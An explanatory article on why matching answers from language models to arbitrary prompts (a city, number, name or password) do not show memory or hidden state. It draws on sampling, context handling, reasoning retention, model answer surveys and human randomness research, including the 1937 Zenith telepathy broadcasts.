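# Predictable model choices as a confound in tests of memory and hidden state

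## Why a matching answer may prove nothing

Researchers and curious users often test large language models, the text-generating programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, by asking for an arbitrary choice. They might ask for a number, a word or a tree, where no option is more correct than another. If a model gives nearly everyone the same answer, its answers will match even when nothing connects the two occasions. A match therefore may not show that the model remembered its first answer, held it as a secret or passed it to another copy of itself, even when there are many possible answers.

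In a simple test, an observer tells a model to think of a city and keep it secret, and the model replies that it has one in mind. The observer then makes a fork, a copy of the conversation that continues from the same point, and asks there which city it is. The model answers "Tokyo". Ten messages later in the original conversation, the observer asks the model to reveal its city, and it also answers "Tokyo". In another version of the test, the observer closes the conversation, opens a new one the next day, asks for a city and again gets "Tokyo".

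At least four explanations fit the match:

- The model stored its choice somewhere out of the user's sight and retrieved it later. Information of this kind, which a system keeps and uses but which does not appear in the visible conversation, is hidden state.
- The city was in the text that the model was working from. The user may have mentioned a flight to Tokyo.
- A memory feature saved the city from an earlier conversation and inserted it into the new one.
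- The model would have said Tokyo anyway.

An observer looking for stored choices can easily overlook the possibility that the model would have said Tokyo anyway, because the observer may think about how many cities there are rather than how often the model names each one. Those frequencies can be very uneven. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models to name a tree, and 95% of the answers were "oak".

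### How a model arrives at one city

A model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given all the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again for the next one. This draw, called sampling, is the only step that is random by design. Until the software draws a token that names a city or begins to name one, the model has probabilities for many cities, but none has been chosen.

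Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of that token is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

At a temperature of 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these are 60% for Tokyo, 30% for Paris and 10% for Lisbon. Raising the temperature to 2 lowers Tokyo only to 47%, still ahead of Paris at 33%. Lowering it to 0.3 raises Tokyo to 91%. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) used 0.3 to approximate ordinary deployment when testing whether models can keep a secret word. As the temperature approaches zero, the software takes the most probable token every time, so repeated answers to the same prompt provide almost no evidence about memory.

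An observer may not control the temperature, because the provider may set it regardless of what is requested. When Parikh reran the census with a requested temperature of zero, 47 of the 105 routes to a model ignored the request, including those to every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on.

The probabilities also depend on how the developer trained the model. The developer first trains it to continue text from a huge collection, which produces a base model. A base model given "Name a city." may well continue with "Name a river.", as if completing a worksheet. The developer then trains it further to follow requests, which produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind people use in chat. This further training teaches the model to give an answer, but it also shifts the probabilities of the answers, so a base model's habits are a poor guide to how often the tuned model will produce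 "Tokyo".

### What can pass from one turn to the next

A chat assistant does not follow a conversation continuously, though people naturally picture a single listener who has been there the whole time. OpenAI's guide to conversation state describes each request to its models as "independent and stateless". On every turn, software has to supply the earlier messages again, and the model processes them along with the new one. The model can use only the material in that request, called its context, and what training left in its weights, the fixed numbers that define the model.

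In the city test, the visible transcript contains the instruction to pick a city and the model's reply that it has done so, but not the name of a city. If the model receives only this transcript, there is no record of whether it "chose" Tokyo or Paris, and it samples a city afresh when asked to reveal its choice.

However, the text the model receives can differ from the transcript on the screen. *Context windows*, by Claude's maker Anthropic, also counts the developer's standing instructions, documents, tool results and tool definitions as context. For some Claude models, the service adds notes about how much space remains. In a long conversation, compaction can replace early messages with a summary, which might keep or omit a passing mention of Tokyo.

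A new session does not always start a new conversation. OpenAI's service lets developers attach a stored conversation to later requests and keep using it across sessions and devices. An observer who reopens the application and asks for a city may unknowingly be continuing yesterday's conversation.

Saved computations are a less familiar candidate. As a model processes text, it computes a long list of intermediate numbers, called activations, for each token and uses them to process later tokens. Services often cache these numbers to avoid computing them twice. OpenAI, for instance, lets developers using GPT-5.6 mark which opening sections of a prompt to cache.

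After the words "I have one in mind", the cached activations may already lean towards Tokyo. But the weights do not change during a conversation, so the activations follow from the text. If someone deletes the cache and feeds in the same tokens, the model computes the same activations again, apart from small rounding differences. Any fresh copy of the model that receives the transcript will therefore lean the same way. The cache saves the time and money of recomputing the activations, but it adds no private record of a choice that the text leaves open.

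### Reasoning traces, and a rule that has changed

Many current models write a reasoning trace, text for their own use, before they answer. A model asked to think of a city can write "I'll go with Tokyo" in the trace, then tell the user only that it has a city in mind. The user usually cannot read the trace. The model can look up its choice on the next turn only if it receives the trace again. Otherwise it has to choose again, and a matching answer means it picked the same city twice.

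In November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues asked Gemini 3 to host a game of Hangman, in which one player thinks of a word and the other guesses its letters. The displayed summary of the model's reasoning showed that it chose "GALAXY". When the user asked whether the word contained an A, the model reasoned from a different word, "JUNGLE", and answered no. The researchers attributed such failures to chat services that discard reasoning between turns. Other models became far more consistent at Hangman when the researchers kept all earlier reasoning in context.

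The researchers' explanation no longer holds for chat services in general. An older version of Anthropic's documentation, *Understanding the context window*, stated that the service automatically removed thinking from previous turns, but the current rule depends on the model. OpenAI made a similar change with GPT-5.6, according to its guide to reasoning models.

| Developer | Models that drop earlier reasoning by default | Models that keep it by default |
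|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Those released before GPT-5.6 | The GPT-5.6 family |
| Anthropic | Opus models before 4.5, Sonnet models before 4.6, Haiku models up to 4.5 | Opus 4.5 and later, Sonnet 4.6 and later, Haiku 5.5, Fable 5 and 5.1, Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and 5.1 |

These are defaults, and software developers can change them in their applications. Anthropic allows an override in either direction. OpenAI lets developers choose on models that support both behaviours, which also include GPT-6.1 Sol. Each OpenAI response has a field that gives the mode in force, so an observer need not guess it from the model's name. Because the reasoning text is hidden, the observer can tell whether earlier reasoning was eligible for reuse but not whether it contained a city. The model may have written no reasoning at all for such a simple request, in which case there would be nothing to reuse under either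 setting.

Even a model that normally keeps its reasoning can lose it partway through a test. OpenAI's models can reuse reasoning only within one family, so switching from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 discards it. Anthropic sends developers the reasoning in encrypted blocks, which their software returns with each exchange, according to Anthropic's help page. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* states that on the newest Claude models, a block remains valid only while everything before it stays the same, and only some other models can use it. For several models, including Claude Fable 5.2, a block also works only in the account that produced it or a linked one.

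A fork that only adds a new question leaves the reasoning trace usable. If the observer edits an earlier message, the service rejects the request, unless the developer has chosen to have it drop the affected reasoning and let the model answer without it. A change of model can be harder to notice. Claude Opus 5.5 cannot use reasoning from Claude Fable 5.1, so the service leaves it out and returns no error. If the conversation goes back to Fable 5.1, the reasoning becomes available again. Some applications switch models automatically, for example after a refusal. The model could then appear to lose a secret and later recover it with no change in the visible chat, although the response lists any reasoning that the service dropped.

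A match within a single conversation can therefore mean different things for different models. In an ordinary chat where only the messages carry forward, GPT-5.1 picks "Tokyo" anew at the reveal. GPT-5.6 may instead be retrieving something it wrote ten messages earlier, even though the two conversations can look identical on the screen.

### What can pass into a new conversation

A new conversation normally starts without the earlier transcript or reasoning. A memory feature can bring some of that material back by saving text or summaries from past conversations and inserting what seems relevant into later ones.

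Baldelli and colleagues examined four memory systems of this type during games of Hangman. In one example, a system called Mem0 recorded that the user wanted to guess the letter H, had set a limit of six lives, and had asked for an existing English word in lowercase. It did not record the secret word, which had never appeared in the conversation.

In the city test, an observer who asks for the city at the end of the first conversation, to confirm it, puts "Tokyo" into the text that a memory feature draws on. If the model says "Tokyo" again the next day, it may be remembering that answer rather than a city it had secretly chosen. A memory feature can also hint at an answer without any record of a choice. For example, a saved note that the user is learning Japanese might be enough to make Tokyo more likely.

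Conversations do not ordinarily change a model's weights as they happen. A developer could train a later model on old transcripts, but that takes a separate training run, and OpenAI states that it does not train on data sent through its developer interface without explicit consent. If the observer has switched off the memory feature, opened a new conversation and kept Tokyo out of the prompt, the first answer has no ordinary way to influence the second, but the model can still say Tokyo again.

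### The comparison that gives a match its meaning

Suppose a doctor reports that seven of ten patients recovered after taking a new medicine. This is weak evidence that the medicine worked until someone finds out how many similar patients recover without it. Statisticians would call this baseline a null distribution, meaning the results a test would give if the effect it looks for were absent.

For the new-conversation version of the city test, the observer could build a rough baseline in an afternoon by asking for a city in the same words in a hundred fresh conversations, with the same model, the same settings and no memory feature. If 60 of the hundred answers are Tokyo, an observer who has written down "Tokyo" should expect a match about six times in ten with no memory at work. Someone who assumed a thousand equally likely cities would put that chance at one in a thousand, which makes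 the match look 600 times rarer than it is.

A test within one conversation needs a different baseline, because the transcript affects the answer. The observer would give fresh copies of the model the visible messages, without any reasoning trace, and ask each copy to reveal the city. A model told to keep its choice secret may still make a common one. In the Hangman games of Baldelli and colleagues, one model's most frequent secret word was "planet" and another's was "python".

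The same question arises when researchers compare answers by meaning rather than by exact wording. Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined a prominent claim that language models give strikingly similar replies to open-ended questions. Parikh reports that they found between 20% and 32% of pairs of genuinely different answers passed the study's threshold for similarity. Some convergence remained under the stricter comparison, but part of the apparent agreement was the ordinary resemblance between unrelated answers.

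A count of matches cannot be interpreted without knowing how often the answers would have matched with no memory or contact. This is true whether the test concerns a secret city, a memory of last week's chat or a signal between two models.

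## How concentrated model choices are

Several researchers have repeatedly asked many models the same open questions, which gives a first idea of how often a model would say "Tokyo" anyway. Parikh's census of one-word answers covers the widest range of questions. It includes 105 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1 Sol, made by more than twenty developers.

### The one-word census

Parikh used 96 prompts. Ninety-five follow the pattern "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." and cover foods, tools, places, famous people, brands and abstractions such as virtues. The other is "Pick a word." followed by the same one-word instruction. Parikh planned to send each model every prompt eight times, each time in a fresh conversation with no other instructions and a requested temperature of 1. A few models became unavailable on the service before Parikh added the later prompts. In total, Parikh collected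 78,348 usable answers.

A program converted each reply to lower case, removed punctuation, kept the last word, and merged plurals and spelling variants. It then counted two answers as the same only if the words were identical, so "oak" and "elm" counted as different answers despite their related meanings. Exact matching avoids the problem that Schaeffer and colleagues found in comparisons based on similarity.

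These are some of the leading answers, with their share of everything the models said in that category:

| Prompt | Leading answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Name a desert | Sahara | 99% |
| Name a mountain | Everest | 96% |
| Name a tree | oak | 95% |
| Name a tool | hammer | 95% |
| Name a flower | rose | 92% |
| Pick a word | serendipity | 46% |
| Name a gemstone | diamond | 30% |
| Name a virtue | honesty | 23% |

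In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer took at least 80% of the total. In the median category the leading answer took 58%.

The number of possible answers is a poor predictor of how varied the models' answers will be. There are about 200 countries, but 31% of answers named the same one. "Pick a word" allows any English word, but 372 of 816 answers were "serendipity". The next most common word, "apple", appeared 44 times. The models gave 122 different words in all, so a list without counts would make their choices look much more varied than they were.

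The instruction to reply with one word might push models towards the obvious answer. Parikh checked this by repeating the prompts without the instruction and taking the first answer each reply settled on. In this comparison, oak made up 94% of tree answers with the instruction and 95% without it, and apple made up 83% and 84% of fruit answers. Categories of people were an exception. Picasso was the most common painter in the one-word answers, at 59%, but Vincent van Gogh was the most common without the instruction, perhaps because his usual name does not fit in one word.

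"Serendipity" made up 49% of answers from the 87 models by major developers and 28% of answers from the 18 small, search-based and persona-tuned models, so small or unusual models do not explain the result either.

### Pooled shares and single models

The 95% for oak combines the answers of all 105 models. Someone testing one model needs to know that model's own answer rates, which can be quite different. Claude Fable 5 gave "mango" in all eight of its fruit answers and "gouda" in all eight of its cheese answers, though mango made up only about 13% of the pooled fruit answers. An observer relying on the pooled figure would expect a second "mango" from Fable 5 about one time in eight, but the model gives it almost every time.

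The word "almost" is needed because eight answers are a small sample. A model with a 70% chance of saying "mango" would still say it eight times in a row about 6% of the time.

Parikh scores each model by surprisal, which is high when other models rarely give its answers. For an answer a, the score in bits is

s(a) = −log₂ [(n_a + 1) / (N + V)],

where n_a is the number of times the other models gave that answer, N is the number of answers they gave in the category, and V is the number of different answers seen there. The added 1 keeps the score finite when no other model gave the answer. An answer that makes up half of the other models' replies scores about 1 bit, and one that makes up a quarter scores about 2. An answer that none of the other 104 models gave in eight tries scores nearly 10. The average scores ran from 1.00 bit for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4.

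A model can score high and still be predictable. Fable 5's "mango" is unusual among models, but anyone who has asked Fable 5 before can easily predict it. The number of different answers a model gives to the same prompt shows how much it repeats itself. By Parikh's figures, Opus 4.5 averaged about 1.2 different answers in eight tries and Phi-4 about five.

DeepSeek v3-0324 gave the same answer in all eight separate conversations for 35 of the 96 categories. This consistency could easily be mistaken for perfect recall. DeepSeek v3.2, which descends from the same base model, did so in only 7 categories, so even a closely related model can be a poor substitute for the model under test.

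Newer models are not reliably more or less conventional. The GPT models fell from 2.06 bits for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Claude models fell to 1.00 for Opus 4.5, but Sonnet 5.5 is back at 1.98. Parikh found no clear trend across the six main developers when comparing small models only with small ones and large models only with large ones.

Models generally gave more conventional answers when they reasoned first. Parikh tested 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, and 22 gave more conventional answers under their default settings than with reasoning off. The average score was 1.54 bits by default and 2.10 bits without reasoning. A baseline collected with reasoning off could understate how often a model that reasons gives the popular answer.

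### Second choices and unusual choices

Models that avoid the most common answer tend to choose the same alternative. In Parikh's census, mustard made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup, Tesla made up 95% of the inventors other than Edison, and broccoli made up 83% of the vegetables other than carrot. Two conversations that both skip ketchup will therefore usually agree on mustard, so ignoring favourites such as oak and ketchup and counting only matches on less obvious answers does not rule out predictable matches.

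Models' choices are also concentrated when the prompt asks for something unusual. Parikh gave the prompt "Name an unusual fruit" to the 44 models in an earlier version of the census. They named 12 different fruits, compared with 4 when asked for a fruit. But durian made up 44% of the answers and rambutan 34%, and the top three fruits made up 84%. Someone who thinks of durian as a rare choice would find a match on "durian" far more impressive than a match on "apple", even though durian is the models' most common answer to this prompt.

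### Random numbers

*FLIPS* (2026), a paper on identifying models by their attempts at random sequences, credits Hopkins and Renda (2023) with the first study of how language models generate random numbers. Hopkins and colleagues asked models for whole sequences and found that the numbers did not always follow the even distribution requested. Generating a sequence differs from making a single choice, though, because the model can see the numbers it has already given and avoid repeating them.

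*Deterministic or probabilistic?* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025) asked models for one number per call, using the prompt "Give me a random number between 1 and X" followed by a request to return only the number. The experiment made 100 separate calls for each combination of six models, seven languages, three ranges and six temperatures, or 75,600 calls in all. The models were DeepSeek-R1 (a 14-billion-parameter version), Gemini 2.0, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-4.

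When picking a number from 1 to 5, the models mostly chose 3, followed by 4. From 1 to 10, they chose 7 most often, and it made up about 80% of answers from GPT-4o-mini, Phi-4 and Gemini 2.0. From 1 to 100, the popular numbers included 37, 42, 47 and 73. Only DeepSeek-R1 and Llama went below 20 or above 90, and they rarely did.

Phi-4 was the most unconventional model in Parikh's census, but when prompted in Spanish for a number from 1 to 5, it gave only 3 and 4 at every temperature. A model that varies its answers about trees or cheeses may hardly vary them when asked for a number.

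The language of the prompt could change a model's favourite number. DeepSeek-R1 preferred 5 over 7 when the prompt was in Chinese, and Llama preferred 8 in Chinese and Russian. Language also changed how strongly a model favoured the same number. At a temperature of 2, Gemini 2.0 chose 7 in all 100 English calls, 92 of the Hindi calls, 54 of the Spanish and 34 of the Japanese.

Temperature had less effect than one might expect. In Chinese, GPT-4o-mini chose only one number at a temperature of 0.1 and six different numbers at 2, but roughly 10–15% of its replies at 2 also contained nonsense. Gemini gave its 100 sevens in English at the highest temperature tested. This can happen when one answer is probable enough. If 7 has a probability of 99.9% and the only alternative has 0.1%, doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers the probability of 7 only to about 97%.

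Llama's results are harder to explain. Coronado-Blázquez found that they changed little with temperature, and Llama at 0.1 gave the most even spread of any model's results for the range 1 to 5. The formula implies that if a model's answers are visibly spread out at 0.1, they should be nearly even at 1. The software may not have applied the temperature setting, in which case the results don't show how temperature affects Llama.

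DeepSeek-R1 was the only one of the six models that displayed a reasoning trace. Its traces mentioned dice, coin flips, the time of day and the digits of pi, and sometimes went through about 40 candidate numbers before the answer. Its answers were still far from random. Coronado-Blázquez also found that the number at the end of the trace often differed from the one the model gave, so a trace that ends with "53" is weak evidence that a model like this will give 53 when asked.

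Bruckner (2026) collected a larger set of measurements in *One Token Is Enough*, which tries to identify models by their habits. Bruckner asked 165 models for random numbers, letters, words, colours, animals, cities and coin flips, as well as favourite numbers and colours. Each model answered in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, normally 30 times per question at a temperature of 1. Bruckner turned reasoning off and excluded models that do not allow this, so the figures are for immediate answers.

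For the median combination of model, question and language, the most common answer made up 71% of replies. In 2,040 of the 6,600 combinations, the model gave the same answer every time. When asked for a number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max gave 42 in all 30 tries, while Claude Sonnet 5's answers concentrated on 47 and Llama 3.3's on 53. GPT-4o's answers were mainly 42, 37 and 57.

A model's size does not guarantee that its choices will be concentrated or varied. *Llama 3.2 1B Instruct Behavioral Fingerprint* (2026), a web page that displays Bruckner's data for one of the smallest models, lists 23 for all 30 answers. On the equivalent page for a larger Llama model, *Llama 3.1 8B Instruct Behavioral Fingerprint* (2026), the most common number is 53, which accounts for 6 of 30 answers.

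The same model can also behave differently when a different company runs it. Bruckner measured the distance between pairs of answer distributions, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no answers in common). Two halves of the data for one model typically differed by 0.14, the level expected from small samples. The same model on two services typically differed by 0.23, and GPT-4 on Microsoft's and OpenAI's services differed by 0.39. Two different models typically differed by 0.46. Possible causes of the differences between services include updates and quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save computing power. So a baseline from one service may not suit a test on another.

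### Cities and countries

Researchers have studied models' choices of cities less than their choices of numbers. *Golden Gate Bridge, as Always?* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined which places 11 language models name for about 300 types of geographical feature. *Geography According to ChatGPT* (Janowicz, Mai and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight of those models mostly named Paris when asked for a city. All 11 consistently chose the San Diego Zoo when asked for a zoo.

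*GPT-5.5 Behavioral Fingerprint* (2026) shows the counts that Bruckner collected for a more recent model. Asked 30 times in English for a random city, GPT-5.5 named Valencia 9 times, Lisbon 8 times and Kyoto 6 times. Tokyo and Copenhagen came up twice each, Quito, Reykjavik and Barcelona once each, and Paris not at all.

GPT-5.5 is only one model, and asking for a "random" city may lead a model away from the city it would otherwise name first, so these counts don't show that newer models in general name Paris less often. They do show why an observer should measure the model and prompt actually in use. If GPT-5.5 gives Tokyo in 2 of 30 tries, a match on Tokyo is much less likely to be a coincidence than it would be for a model that gives Tokyo 60% of the time. Thirty tries are enough to identify Valencia and Lisbon as common answers, but they give only a rough estimate of how rare Tokyo is.

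The language of the prompt matters here as well. These are GPT-5.5's leading answers to the same requests in English and Chinese, with the number of times each appeared in 30 tries:

| Request | In English | In Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Random number, 1 to 10 | 7 (30) | 7 (30) |
| Random number, 1 to 100 | 47 (19) | 47 (24) |
| Coin flip | tails (28) | heads (23) |
| Random colour | purple and blue (15 each) | blue (25) |
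| Random animal | giraffe (12) | dolphin (12) |
| Random city | Valencia (9) | Lisbon (6) |

In the coin flip, GPT-5.5 strongly favours one answer in English and the other in Chinese. Its city answers were much more varied in Chinese, with 18 different cities in 30 tries, compared with 8 in English.

Models also have strong favourites among countries, and these differ between models. Janowicz and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 named Brazil in 190 of 200 tries, while GPT-5 mostly named Japan and chose Brazil only four times. Even consecutive models from one developer may therefore have different favourites. Parikh's figure of 31% for the leading country pools many models, so it can make each one look less predictable than it is.

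### Invented names and passwords

Voss (2026), in *AI names*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for character names 100 times for each of several occupations, and the model named the software developer Marcus Chen every time. A name in a story may therefore not be stronger evidence of memory or hidden state than a number between 1 and 10, even though there are many more possible names.

Another role produced more variety, including at least 36 full names that appeared only once. But 12 of those 36 characters had the first name Elena, so whether two characters match depends on whether the rule compares full names or first names. Elena Volkov and Elena Rousseau have different full names, but an observer who noticed two Elenas might well think the model had remembered the first.

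Models also favor a few choices when they write stories. IFLScience's *AI Is Obsessed With A Lighthouse Keeper Called Elias Thorne* describes an analysis of 20,000 stories from four models. The name Elias appeared in more than a quarter of the stories, and 88% contained at least one of 11 terms, including Elara and Mara.

A model's choices can also be correlated. 404 Media's *The AI Ghosts Contaminating Academic Publishing* describes research that found certain names appearing together more often than others, and gives Aris Thorne and Lena Petrova as names that Gemini repeatedly produces. If a model tends to introduce two characters together, a match on the second is not independent of a match on the first, and multiplying the two probabilities would make the result look much rarer than it is.

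Passwords are an extreme case, since a good password is unpredictable. The security company Irregular gave Claude Opus 4.6 the prompt "Please generate a password" in 50 fresh conversations at a temperature of 0.7. The results, all listed in Irregular's *Vibe Password Generation*, included only 30 different passwords, and one of them, `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`, appeared 18 times.

Tools that estimate password strength rated a typical model-generated password at about 100 bits, which would mean a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of guessing it. If the true frequency of the most common password is 18 in 50, its surprisal is about 1.5 bits. With the temperature raised to 1, the highest Claude accepts, the same password still appeared twice in ten tries.

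GPT-5.2 rarely repeated a whole password in Irregular's test, but nearly all its passwords began with "v", and almost half of those continued with "Q". Almost half of Gemini 3 Flash's passwords began with "K" or "k". As with the Elenas, a rule that counts partial matches would find many more coincidences than one that requires identical strings.

### Small changes of wording

Two prompts that seem interchangeable to a person can produce very different distributions of answers. In Parikh's census, "Name a gemstone" was one of the most evenly divided prompts, with diamond at 30%, sapphire at 27%, ruby at 21% and emerald at 14%. When Parikh asked for "a precious stone", to match the wording of an older survey of people, diamond rose to 88%.

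The second figure comes from the 44 models of the earlier census, so the comparison is not exact, but those models did not choose diamond unusually often. Among the 41 that Parikh later retested, sapphire was the most common gemstone choice in July 2026, and diamond had overtaken it by the autumn. The top two answers were so close that a small shift changed their order. Of the 31 categories Parikh measured in both periods, the only other one whose most common answer changed was insects, from ant to butterfly.

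Even moving the word "please" can change a model's favourite. Janowicz and colleagues sent GPT-5.1 two versions of the same request, 200 times each, at a temperature of 0.3. "Name a country, please." produced Japan 168 times, while "Please name a country." produced Canada 104 times. A baseline measured with the first version would therefore give the wrong favourite for a memory test that used the second.

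Wording can also affect how the answer is produced. Coding agents can run a program to generate a password instead of inventing one themselves. Irregular found that Claude Code with Opus 4.6 usually ran a standard program that produces random characters when asked "Please generate a password", but tended to make up a password when asked "Please suggest a password". A baseline measured with the first request would therefore show almost no repeated passwords, and could not be used to estimate how often the second request produces the same one.

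## How people choose, and an early false case of telepathy

People also have favourite answers when no option is better than another. Psychologists studied these favourites long before language models existed. In 1938, for example, Louis Goodfellow used them to explain why radio listeners seemed to be reading minds.

### The popularity of seven

In 1976, Michael Kubovy and Joseph Psotka described asking 558 passersby for "the first number that comes to mind between 0 and 9". Ansari (2026) reports in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* that when Kubovy and Psotka pooled the answers with those from three earlier studies, 28.4% of 1,770 people had chosen 7. If all ten digits were equally popular, the figure would have been 10%. A supposed mind reader who always guessed 7 would be right more than a quarter of the time.

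Kubovy and Psotka tested whether people simply like 7, which has cultural associations such as the days of the week and the deadly sins. As Leslie recounts in *Catch-up service*, they asked another group for a number between 6 and 15. There were still ten options, including 7, but its share fell to 17%. Two other groups, of 166 and 139 people, chose from the twenties and the seventies.

| Range | Number | Share who chose it |
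|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | 7 | 28.4% |
| 6 to 15 | 7 | 17% |
| 20 to 29 | 27 | 27.7% |
| 70 to 79 | 77 | 15.5% |

A liking for 7 would not explain why people chose it so much less often when only the other options changed. It would also make 77 a strong favourite, since it has two sevens.

Kubovy and Psotka proposed that people try to give an answer that looks spontaneous, so they avoid any number with an obvious reason behind it. In the range 0 to 9, they can rule out 0 and 1 as endpoints and perhaps 5 as the midpoint. The numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8 form one familiar group, and 3, 6 and 9 form another, which leaves only 7. On this account, 77 is unpopular because it looks trite.

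Kubovy and Psotka offered the elimination as a conjecture. The popularity of 27 does not fit it well, because 27 is a multiple of 3, but people may consider only the last digit when the first is fixed.

Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2001), in *Randomness and Coincidences*, turned the idea into a calculation. They scored each digit x by comparing how probable it is under a random process and under a process with some regularity:

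random(x) = log [P(x | random) / P(x | regular)].

The random process gives each digit a probability of 1/10. The regular process first picks one of eight sources with equal probability, then draws a digit from it. Four of the sources are the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3, the multiples of 5, and the powers of 2. Three more contain a single digit each (0, 1 and 9). The last contains all ten digits, so every digit can appear.

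The digit 7 can come only from the eighth source, so its probability under the regular process is 1/8 × 1/10, or 1/80. It is eight times as probable under the random process. The same ratio is about 1.8 for 3, 1.3 for 6 and 0.4 for 0, so a person who wants to look random should say 7.

These scores rank the digits almost exactly as the 1,770 people did, with a rank correlation of 0.99. There are only ten digits to rank, though, and Griffiths and Tenenbaum chose the sets already knowing Kubovy and Psotka's explanation. The close fit shows that the explanation can account for the data, but another explanation might too.

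Culture may still play some part. Of the people choosing a number from 6 to 15, 17% chose 7, more than the 10% expected if all ten numbers were equally popular. *A short note on number preference* describes the preference for 7 as usual "at least in Europe and the USA" and argues for reconciling the cognitive and cultural explanations.

The numbers people like and the numbers they call random also seem to be related over a larger range. Nelson (2013), in *The Consistency of Random Numbers*, asked one group of people for their favourite number between 1 and 100 and another group for a random one. Numbers that were popular in one group tended to be popular in the other, with a correlation of 0.48. The favourites included 7, 13, 42 and 69. The most common random answers stood out less, with 5, 67 and 69 tied for first place. The random numbers were also larger, averaging 46.9 compared with 30.7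 for the favourites.

Nelson's statistics imply about 570 participants, or roughly three answers per number in each group. That is enough to show the overall relationship but not to establish people's favourite "random" number.

### Why random sequences alternate too much

People writing a random sequence can see or remember their earlier choices and adjust the next one, so their habits differ from those of people naming a single number. In *Not all numbers are equal*, Towse, Loetscher and Brugger (2014) found that adults who produced random sequences of numbers from 1 to 10 favoured small numbers, while children, mostly aged 8 to 11, favoured relatively large ones. The popularity of 7 as a single answer is therefore a poor guide to how often it will appear in a list.

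When people invent a sequence of coin tosses, their best-known habit is switching too often between heads and tails. A fair coin switches, on average, on half of the tosses after the first. Griffiths and Tenenbaum put the rate for invented sequences at about 60%. People avoid long runs of one outcome, though a real coin produces them regularly.

People also misjudge sequences that someone else has produced. In *Subjective randomness as statistical inference*, Griffiths, Daniels and colleagues describe an experiment in which Falk and Konold asked 97 people to rate the randomness of sequences of 21 heads and tails. A fair coin would switch between heads and tails about 10 times in such a sequence, but people rated sequences with about 14 switches as the most random. In other experiments, people also considered a sequence less random if it was symmetrical, like HHHHTTTT, or repeated itself,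 like HHTTHHTT.

Nickerson reviewed research on how people produce and recognize random sets in 2002 and concluded, in a line Griffiths and colleagues quote, that "people are not very good at these tasks". Psychologists disagree about why. Some blame short-term memory, because a person who can recall only the last few choices may try to balance those few. But people show similar preferences when judging grids, which they can see all at once. Neuringer also found in 1986 that teaching people the statistics of random sequences could remove their biases, which suggests that memory is not the only cause.

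Kahneman and Tversky suggested instead that people expect even a short stretch of coin flips to reflect the odds, with about as many heads as tails. Switching often keeps every stretch balanced. This explains the coin sequences well, but it is hard to see how a single 7 could reflect the odds of ten equally likely digits.

Griffiths and colleagues propose that a result looks random to people when a random process explains it better than any pattern they can think of, which would account for both cases. HHHHHHHH and HTHTTHTT are equally probable results of eight fair coin tosses, but people easily recognize the first as all heads, just as they easily recognize 6 as an even number. People who try to be unpredictable by avoiding patterns will reject many of the same options, so they can end up with the same answers.

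### The Zenith broadcasts

In 1937, the American company Zenith Radio broadcast a series of telepathy experiments. Its president, Eugene McDonald, believed in telepathy and put two psychologists from Northwestern University, Goodfellow and Robert Gault, in charge. According to Time's *Radio*, ten senders sat in a room in Chicago on Sunday nights and concentrated on items that a roulette wheel had selected. Listeners wrote down what they thought the senders were transmitting and mailed in their answers.

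Many of the targets were sequences of five symbols, each with two options, such as heads or tails, light or dark, or black or white. There are 32 such sequences, so a listener who chose evenly among them would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right.

Over 15 broadcasts, Goodfellow counted 572,873 correct answers among about 1,250,000 replies, 4,658 more than the 568,215 expected by chance. That excess is less than 1%, but it is large for so many replies. If each reply had been an independent guess, the standard deviation of the number correct, its typical distance from the expected value, would have been about 560. The excess is more than eight times as large, and independent guessing would produce such a result by luck less than once in a quadrillion experiments.

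Goodfellow nevertheless concluded there was no evidence of extrasensory perception. Listeners preferred certain symbols and patterns, and did well only when the wheel selected a target that matched those preferences. Many people would have written a popular sequence whatever the senders were thinking about.

Goodfellow could check this because the wheel selected different sequences on different occasions. If thoughts were reaching the listeners, their answers should have shifted towards each new target. Griffiths and Tenenbaum report that listeners strongly preferred particular sequences, but that the sequence the senders transmitted had no systematic effect. The lack of an effect is much stronger evidence against telepathy than the preferences alone, since listeners could have had favourites and still received a weak signal.

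Griffiths and Tenenbaum also showed that a simple rule can reproduce most of the listeners' preferences. At each step, the rule looks back over the last symbol, the last two symbols and so on, and favours the next symbol that would make these stretches more balanced. If H_i and T_i are the numbers of heads and tails in the last i symbols, the probability that the kth symbol is heads is

P(heads) = A^λ / (A^λ + B^λ),

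where A is the product of (T_i + 1) and B is the product of (H_i + 1), each taken over i = 1 to k − 1. The number λ sets how strongly earlier symbols affect the choice. If it is zero, the rule behaves like a fair coin.

Griffiths and Tenenbaum set λ to 0.6 to fit answers from 20,099 participants. With that value, the rule gives a 60% chance of tails after one head, about 75% after two heads in a row, and about 87% after three. A fair coin has a 50% chance of tails every time.

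The rule's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the listeners' choices, but only after Griffiths and Tenenbaum left out one sequence, perfect alternation (HTHTH). The rule predicts that people will write this sequence often, but they seldom did. Perfect alternation is an obvious pattern, so people who want to look random avoid it too.

### Many guesses at one target

Shared preferences explain how listeners could score well on a particular target, but the roulette wheel should also have selected unpopular sequences, so the good and bad scores should average out over many broadcasts. The calculation that made the Zenith result look almost impossible wrongly treats more than a million guesses as independent, although thousands of listeners were guessing at the same target.

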